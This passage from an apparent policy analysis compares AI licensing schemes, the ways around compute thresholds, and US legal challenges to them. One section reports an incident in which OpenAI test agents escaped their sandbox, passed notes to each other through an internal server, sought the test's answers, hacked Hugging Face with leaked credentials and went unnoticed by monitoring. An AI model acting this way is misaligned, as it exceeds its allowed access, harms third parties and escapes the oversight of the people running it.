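Belfield would sanction both laboratories and data centers, depending on how culpable each was, and would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight. Under a facility license, the regulator could similarly let a site keep operating but refuse to approve new capacity until the operator or its customer had fixed the problem. This is probably the most credible penalty a facility license can provide, because existing tenants would lose nothing, while a frontier developer that could not expand would soon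 fall behind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during OpenAI's internal tests. The main model involved was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to offer to customers. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

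The trouble began about two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were mostly supposed to have no internet access. They could download software packages from a server called Artifactory, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26, the agents had found a way to make the server fetch material from the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

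On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed under the load on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. A day later, the agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board.

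The agents were looking for the answers to the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed in a public dataset. Over the next three days, the agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and made it public on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the activity until July 19.

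| License | Duty it could have imposed before release | Who would have answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Facility license | Restrict and record connections between the research cluster and the internet | The data center's operator |
| Training license | Contain agents during training and report any that got out | OpenAI |
| Release license | None for the internal model; safety tests for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 Sol only |
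| Developer license | Contain every test, stop one that goes wrong, and report it | OpenAI |

The agents reached the internet through a server that needed access only to download software. If a facility license had required the operator to block all other connections from that part of the network, many of the agents' requests would probably have failed. But Heim and colleagues explain that a provider normally secures the building, the machines and the basic network, while the customer secures its own software. The flawed server was OpenAI's software, and the agents first used it with login details that OpenAI had given them. An operator could have met all the usual security conditions without knowing that the agents were leaving each other notes. A duty to report large training runs would not have alerted anyone in July either, because the agents were taking a test.

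A training license would have applied at the right time if the internal model was above the threshold. The first warning signs came from training runs, and a duty to report unauthorized internet access could have brought in the regulator in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the report would have depended on the right people at OpenAI knowing what had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders responsible for the security response on July 5 did not know about the message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May.

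A release license would have covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data to a public page. Developers run tests like ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. If a release license required such tests, developers would run more of them, so the regulator would also need rules for containing them.

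A developer license would have covered training, testing and both models. Requiring isolated tests would not have been enough, because OpenAI already meant its tests to be isolated and the agents found flaws it didn't know about. A more useful condition would have required OpenAI to halt any test in which an agent escaped and to get the regulator's agreement before resuming. OpenAI would then have had to stop the test after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and explain what had gone wrong and how it had fixed it.

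SB 53 applies to developers, but it did not lead to a report of the hack. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A reporting requirement does little good, even when it applies to the right company, if it excludes testing. If the law had covered this incident and its 15-day deadline had run from May 26, when agents first reached the internet through the server, OpenAI would have had to notify the state by June 10. Mission Local reports that OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The commentator Goryachev says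 that OpenAI asked lawmakers to require monitoring during training and evaluation too.

No regulator could insist on access, so OpenAI decided what outsiders could learn. It invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, while Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the warning signs of May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A licensing authority with powers of inspection would have set its own questions.

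California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. The suit accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

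Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation per entity for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. He also wants an injunction and an order to remedy the alleged nuisance, which could matter far more to OpenAI. If he wins, a judge may set conditions for how OpenAI tests its models. Under a developer license, a regulator would have set those conditions before the tests began.

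## Which license is harder to evade?

A facility license with a low threshold is harder to evade at the frontier than a developer or model license, but it does little about companies a year or two behind. Some companies will arrange their work so that a licensing law doesn't cover it, which may be legal, and others will hide work that the law does cover. A developer could try to get around a facility license by using many small sites or moving its computing abroad. If the license applies to developers or models instead, it could try to obtain a capable model without a large training run of its own, for example by adapting someone else's. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper today than splitting a frontier training run among small sites.

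### Splitting a run among small sites

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. By the formula given earlier, it needs about 2.9×10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 29,000 H100s. Under a facility threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, like the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, the developer could put all of those chips in one site without needing a license. Under ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, it would have to spread them over about 290 sites to avoid a license.

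The number of sites depends on both thresholds, as the table shows for 100-day runs. Its last row uses treaty limits proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Training threshold | Facility threshold | Sites below the threshold needed for the smallest covered run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 1 |
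| 10^26 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s, or about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s | About 19 |

With ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, splitting a training run across 29 sites would be enough to get around its plan. A legislature that lowers the training threshold without changing the facility threshold makes splitting easier.

The sites would also have to work together. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

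Researchers have found a way to greatly reduce the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed record of what changed. The sites average the changes and all continue from the same point. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from each operation.

In experiments, splitting training across eight sites reduced effective compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates to a sixfold loss with 10,000 sites, and the same rule gives about a threefold loss with 290. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 290 sites would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 3.3×10^25 FLOP in a single data center. To match an undivided run in the same 100 days, the developer would need about 1,150 sites and 115,000 chips, since every added site increases the loss. The actual loss could be quite different, because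 nobody has published a training run of this type with anywhere near 290 sites.

### The largest distributed runs so far

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run yet carried out over the internet. Anyone with suitable equipment could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together perform about 1.8×10^16 FLOP/s, less than a fifth of ControlAI's facility threshold. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

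| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 0.06% | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 0.5% | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | About 7×10^20 FLOP | 0.0007% | 82% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, compared Covenant-72B to a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

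Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after two days to save money. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text), a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents the run as a test of the system. Each Covenant participant had to hold the entire model, whereas Macrocosmos divided each copy among 16 chips in different places, so a participant needed only one chip. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in a single data center, and the system also spent 22 minutes of every 122 synchronizing. If the method works for a full training run, even very small sites could contribute to a large model. So far, the evidence comes from a company promoting the technology.

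### How far splitting could scale

Epoch AI thinks that existing techniques could probably support a frontier training run over the internet and that collecting enough chips would be the harder part. In December 2025, it found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet training runs would take about five and a half years to catch up.

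To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a site capable of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that the largest networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

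Distributed training runs could pass a fixed legal threshold long before they catch up with the best models, because the threshold doesn't rise with the frontier. If runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's size, one would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. That growth rate is a generous assumption, because the growth started from a tiny base and depends on people volunteering or renting out their chips.

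Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates distributed training runs much larger than anyone has attempted. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed today's training thresholds using only small, unreported sites, though at a much higher cost than in one data center. As remedies, Rahman favors tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and setting a threshold for a site's memory as well as its speed, because memory limits the size of the model a site can train.

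A tracking system would have to be very accurate. According to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. The 29,000 needed for the example above are less than 0.2% of that, so a registry could account for 99.8% of the world's chips and still miss them. The inefficiency of splitting helps the regulator, since a developer that needs four times as many chips has to hide them all and trust far more landlords and technicians to stay quiet.

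If the law licensed operators and counted all their sites together, a company that openly owned 290 small sites would need a license. Counting together all sites that work on the same job would also cover separate owners who cooperate, as Covenant's participants did, but officials would first have to learn that the sites were connected.

Large companies may also split training simply because a single location doesn't have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would be far above any proposed facility threshold, so this split would not evade a facility license.

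### Renting from several providers

A developer could instead divide its training run among several licensed cloud companies, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring". Suppose the developer in the earlier example rented a third of its chips from each of three providers. Each provider could correctly calculate from its invoices that the customer had not performed 10^26 operations in its data centers. The developer would evade the training license even though every data center had a facility license. With only three sites, it would lose little efficiency.

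*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that a provider might notice a customer's machines regularly exchanging data with another company's, but that detection would be difficult unless providers share information. The simplest remedy would be for every provider to report its large customers to one authority, which could add up each customer's use across providers. Providers would need to check who owns each customer, because a developer could otherwise split its rentals among shell companies.

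*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among providers to splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering rules. U.S. banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and dividing a deposit to stay below that amount is a crime. A licensing law could similarly ban dividing a training run to avoid a threshold. Prosecutors would then have to prove why the developer had divided it, and a developer could say that no single provider had enough chips.

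The same paper discusses a more fundamental objection from a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He argues that for a government to control it as a general capability would require total control over networks of computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. This would be a strong argument against licensing every use of AI, but it is weaker against licensing frontier training, which still takes place in a few very large buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this could change within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

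### Moving abroad

A country's facility license ordinarily applies only within its borders. Chinese developers have rented chips in other countries to get around American export controls, and an American developer could do the same to avoid an American facility license. It would not need to build a data center abroad if a foreign cloud company had enough capacity. The United States could reach foreign facilities by adding safety conditions to its export licenses for chips, as the diffusion rule did with security conditions. Few other countries could do this, because few control a product that foreign data centers need.

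A developer license is harder to evade by renting chips abroad, because the law could require any company that is incorporated or does business in the country to get permission for its training, wherever the chips are. To avoid this, the company would have to relocate its management and probably many of its researchers.

| What moves abroad | Facility license | Training or developer license | Release license |
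|---|---|---|---|
| The computing only | No longer applies | Applies if the law covers the company's work abroad | Applies |
| The company and its computing | No longer applies | Probably no longer applies | Applies if the company offers the model in the country |

A release license would still give the country some influence over a company that had left entirely, because the company would need permission to sell to customers there. The EU's AI Act similarly covers general-purpose models offered in the European Union, wherever the developer is based. But a release license would not stop a company from using its model internally in another country. If the company published the model's parameters abroad for anyone to download, officials would struggle to keep copies out.

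A strict law in one country also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Licensing is less drastic than a halt, but if it delayed domestic developers by more than six months, foreign ones could take the lead. For that reason, Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement.

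### Stopping just below a training threshold

A developer can also legally avoid a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by planning a run of 9.9×10^25 FLOP, and it gives up little capability by doing so. By one common estimate, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, three or four days of progress would make up for the missing 1%, and less than eight months would make up for using only half the threshold.

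The usual remedy is to let officials include models below the compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thinks this power depends in practice on regulators having a short list of leading companies to watch. Regulators would notice a new OpenAI model of 9.9×10^24 FLOP, but might never hear of one from a company they didn't know. A developer license avoids part of the problem, because a company that already holds one can't escape its conditions by making its next model slightly smaller.

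A developer is less likely to evade a license by splitting into subsidiaries than by shrinking its training run, because a law can treat subsidiaries under common control as one company. Companies with no common owner are harder to regulate. One could train a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and sell it to another, which could train it with 6×10^25 more. The finished model would have taken 1.2×10^26 FLOP, but neither company would have used more than 10^26. To cover such cases, the law would need to count all the compute used throughout the model's history, as Aguirre's method does, and require sellers to pass on their records.

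### Open-weight models and distillation

A company that starts from an open-weight model can skip most of the training computation. According to Scher and colleagues, two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP to train. If a company added 10^24 FLOP of its own training to gpt-oss-120B, the total would be about 6×10^24 FLOP, below both ControlAI's threshold and the EU's. The company would need about 290 H100s for 100 days, so ControlAI's facility license would apply if the chips were in one place. With a tenth as much additional training, it would need about 29 chips, and neither license would apply.

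This route undermines a license more when open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the six-month lag that Scher and colleagues estimated for the nearest Chinese company roughly indicates how far behind open-weight models were in 2025. A company that built on such a model would start a few months behind the frontier without paying for the original training. If dangerous abilities first appeared in licensed models, regulators might have only those months to prepare before unlicensed companies had them too.

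Revoking the license of an open-weight model can stop its developer from distributing it, but copies already downloaded will keep working. The regulator's last good opportunity to act is therefore when the developer is deciding whether to publish. The four senators' framework of 2024 would have given the regulator a say at that point. A regulator could also set a separate, lower threshold for additional training. Rahman notes that the draft treaty bans fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for original training.

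Some developers copy a stronger model's abilities without having its parameters. They ask it a large number of questions and train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. The computing required is small. A standard estimate for training is:

Training compute (FLOP) = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers would take about 4×10^21 FLOP, or about 1/24,000 of 10^26 FLOP. Two H100s could do it in 100 days. No plausible threshold for training or facilities would cover this work, although the developer would need a reasonably good model to start with. Aguirre's method would also count the computing that went into the stronger model. But officials would have to know where the answers came from, and a developer that had collected them secretly would not tell them.

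The owner of the stronger model is better placed to stop distillation because it can see which customers request unusually many answers. A license for that company could require it to verify its customers, limit bulk use and report suspicious accounts. Distillation is one of the few evasion routes that a developer license can address but a facility license cannot, since a data center operator doesn't normally see the questions or the answers.

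Open-weight models and distillation both depend on someone else having trained a good model first. They let an unlicensed company follow the licensed ones, probably with a weaker model, but don't by themselves advance the frontier. A government that mainly wants to supervise the first appearance of a dangerous ability can tolerate some of this evasion. If it wants to keep the ability from spreading, licensing large training runs won't be enough.

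### Algorithmic progress

Every compute threshold weakens as methods improve, because the same result takes less compute. The compute needed falls to an estimated third each year, a rate Scher and colleagues also use. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the required computing halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, the same result would take 3×10^25 FLOP at the slow end of that range and 3.6×10^24 at the fast end. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of average progress. Another advance of that size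 could make a threshold obsolete before a legislature had time to respond.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated in two opposite ways. It gradually brings in models well behind the frontier, and it stops covering models as capable as those it was written to control. A government concerned about the most advanced models at any given time should raise its threshold over time, while one concerned about a particular danger, such as help with designing a weapon, should lower it.

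Lowering a training threshold is easy, but the regulator also has to find the smaller runs. To keep up with threefold annual progress, ControlAI's facility threshold would have to fall from about 100 H100s to about 11 in two years. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if the trend continues. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. At that point a facility license would no longer be workable, and a license for model training would be mostly unenforceable because officials would have no practical way to detect violations.

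### Reinforcement learning and run-time computing

Developers now spend more of their computing on things other than the initial training run. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Developers also use more compute when running models, as OpenAI did with o1. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Caputo argues that such methods weaken laws based on the size of initial training. He wrote in January 2025, when many people thought that larger initial runs were producing diminishing returns. His argument holds even if larger runs still improve models, as long as developers can get similar gains in other ways.

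A training threshold can include reinforcement learning if the law says so clearly. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computing used for training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch that language quite far to cover reasoning models. Suppose a developer used 6×10^25 FLOP for initial training and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The developer would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if both counted, for a total of 1.2×10^26. Computing that customers use at run time would not count whether or not reinforcement learning did.

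A facility threshold depends on the chips' capacity, so it covers all of these activities. At 40% utilization, a 10^20 FLOP/s site could perform about 1.3×10^27 operations in a year. It would need a license whether it used them to train one model or to answer billions of questions. The shift therefore weakens training thresholds more than facility thresholds.

But it also makes large facilities less necessary. Separate copies of a model can answer separate questions without exchanging data, so a company that ran its model on 290 small sites would avoid most of the loss it would suffer by training there. Reinforcement learning falls in between. The sites that generate attempts at problems can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need constant contact with the site that updates it. In a run called INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines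 to generate attempts. According to Epoch AI, those machines used four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. At that ratio, 80% of the computing in such a run could be done at scattered small sites.

A regulator could respond by adding up the capacity that each company uses to run its models, wherever the chips are. Aguirre's cap on inference is a step toward this, though a cap on one facility would be easier to avoid than a cap on the company. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of data, run-time computing and new algorithms. A developer license could require a company to report all three, while a facility license would mainly help monitor run-time computing.

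### A draft treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider these weaknesses serious enough to propose restricting research. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

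Members would also locate the chips that already exist, using supply records, electricity data, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. Tracking only new chips would be easier, but Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the monitored chips to check what people used them for.

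The agreement would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research into better methods of training across many small sites would presumably be restricted for the second reason, since the limit on unmonitored chips is supposed to make such training difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check that these people were not doing it.

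If the restrictions worked, thresholds would last longer. Rahman's simulation assumes that under the agreement, software efficiency would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of about 2.3×10^24 at today's efficiency, compared with 9×10^24 without restrictions. The limit on unmonitored chips could also fall more slowly, which would keep inspectors away from small businesses and private homes for longer.

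Restricting research would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea and that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. A national licensing law that included such restrictions would also be much broader than any of the American proposals described so far, because it would apply to what researchers study as well as what companies build. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public. Lidin and colleagues published their method along with Covenant-72B's parameters. Google DeepMind and Meta have done a lot of research on training across separate sites, partly to reuse older chips and to keep a run going when equipment fails. Licensed companies use this work to run their own data centers, and regulators would have to decide whether to forbid it because an unlicensed developer might use it to train without a data center.

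## Would either license survive a challenge in US courts?

American courts would probably treat a license for a data center as ordinary business regulation, and a license to publish a model as a possible restraint on speech. No court has ruled on either, so lawyers argue from cases about encryption programs, DVD-copying software and files for 3D-printed guns. Both licenses would also need clearer authority from Congress than any existing statute gives, and a state's own license could conflict with laws protecting a "right to compute".

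### The encryption cases

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such measures are unconstitutional. One example is requiring an author to get an official's permission before publishing. If a model counts as speech, a release license is a prior restraint, and a training license may be one too.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required a license to share it, and the State Department refused him one for both the source code and the paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the ruling was narrow. It covered source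 code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before it ruled again, so the best-known authority for the slogan "code is speech" is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but it told judges to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Later courts have mostly sided with the government on that basis. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) collects the cases. The most useful to a licensing authority may be *Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that sellers of software that gave trading advice register with the Commodity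 Futures Trading Commission.

The latest appeals ruling, written by Judge Krause (2026) for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, concerns a New Jersey law that restricts who may receive files for printing guns. The central holding, quoted in Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026), is that the First Amendment does not protect "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The court set out five factors for telling expressive code from other code, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The plaintiffs lost because their complaint had not alleged enough about expression, so an AI developer that pleaded its case more carefully could get further. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court, which has never decided whether software is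 speech, to take the case. They claim in their *Petition and Appendix* (2026) that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

### Whether a model's parameters are speech

Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect a model's parameters, because people don't use them to communicate and even a skilled engineer can't tell what billions of numbers mean without running the model. He borrows an argument from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, also compare parameters to object code, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss.

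*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Paradis regards most algorithms as instructions, which governments have some freedom to regulate, but he considers a model's parameters an encoded collection of speech that people selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He answers the objection that parameters are unreadable numbers by pointing out that a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at a language model's size, development or distribution should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.

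The First Amendment argument against a license is strongest where a developer has deliberately given a model a point of view. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden 2026) notes that Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and train the company's Claude models on it. It compares this with *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as pure speech. The argument is weaker against a law based only on the number of computing operations, because such a law applies whatever values the developer chose. Another weakness is that a model produces answers its developer never saw, unlike a photograph, which shows roughly what the photographer meant it to show. Under current case law, Rozenshtein has the stronger position on publishing parameters, but a court that followed *NetChoice* closely could disagree.

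A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that it does not and warns that protecting this text would threaten safety laws. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that many chatbot answers easily qualify for protection. Mark and Scher take a middle position, arguing that the model has no rights of its own, but that a person who writes with it is still speaking and readers have a right to receive the result. Their argument would help a developer more against a ban on offering a chatbot than against a ban on publishing the model's parameters, since most users never download them.

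### What a license could demand if models are speech

A law that depends on what speech communicates is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law has to be substantially related to an important government interest. The table applies Mark and Scher's analysis to several possible conditions, assuming that a court has found models to be speech.

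| Condition | Likely category | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the chips and record their use | Not a rule about speech | A reasonable basis |
| Get permission for training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Probably content-neutral | A substantial relation to an important interest |
| Prove that the model won't explain how to build a weapon | Content-based | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
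| Keep research findings secret | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Legislators could base a model license on a compute threshold, which is content-neutral but covers many harmless models. A license concerned only with weapons, like the four senators' 2024 framework, would be better tailored but would depend on the content of the model's output.

The developer license's best defense is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the reasoning would extend to models that help people make biological weapons, but that some judges may find the loss of human control over AI too speculative. The government would need much stronger evidence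 to stop publication of research. Mark and Scher cite a rare success in 1979, when a district court barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

A licensing system for speech also needs procedural safeguards, unless a court finds it content-neutral. The law must set clear standards, the agency must decide quickly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Putting that burden on the government would remove much of what makes a license attractive, since most of the proposals require a developer to convince the regulator that its model is safe. Clear standards would also be hard to write, because there is no agreed list of safety requirements.

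A developer license can avoid some of this by regulating how a company protects its computers, contains its tests and reports accidents. *Vartuli* offers some support for this approach, although that case involved registration. But revoking the license would stop every future covered model. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper because of what it had already printed. If models are speech, a company that lost its license would make the newspaper's argument. The government could reply that it had acted because of poor security, and its legal position would be stronger if it suspended only the affected work.

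### Licensing a building full of chips

Mark and Scher say the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. A court would probably see a facility license as regulating conduct, namely running powerful machinery, and this is the strongest defense of such a license. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution took place, because the law it had broken had nothing to do with books. A data center that ignored its security conditions would be in a similar position, even if its customers were training chatbots.

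Regulating hardware rather than speech doesn't fully protect a license from a First Amendment challenge. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used because it singled out the press, even though paper isn't speech. A license that applied only to chips used for language models would invite comparison with that tax. One based on FLOP/s would do so less, because it would also cover weather simulations.

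A facility license raises the same speech problem if it controls which models may be trained. If the operator has to turn away any customer without a training license, the customer can challenge that condition on the same grounds as the training license. A rule that operators refuse to train models that produce certain opinions or information would be worse, because it would make the operators censor on the government's behalf. A statute could limit the effect of a successful challenge by keeping the duties separate, so that if a court struck down the training license, the operator would still have to secure its chips, check its customers' identities and report large jobs.

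### Whether existing statutes are enough

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president secure supplies for national defense. The act allows the government to require companies to fill its orders first, forbid hoarding of scarce materials and collect information. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might let the president tell cloud companies to turn away customers the government had not vetted. AI chips might count as scarce, but a model's parameters could not, since anyone can copy them. The act is therefore closer to supporting a facility license than a model license. But it exists to increase supply, and a permanent license would restrict the use of chips that nobody else needed for defense. Nobody challenged the 2023 order before Trump revoked it, so no court decided whether even the reporting duties were lawful.

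Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers export law to apply most clearly to a model's parameters, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic went beyond parameters and covered anyone abroad who merely used the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality.

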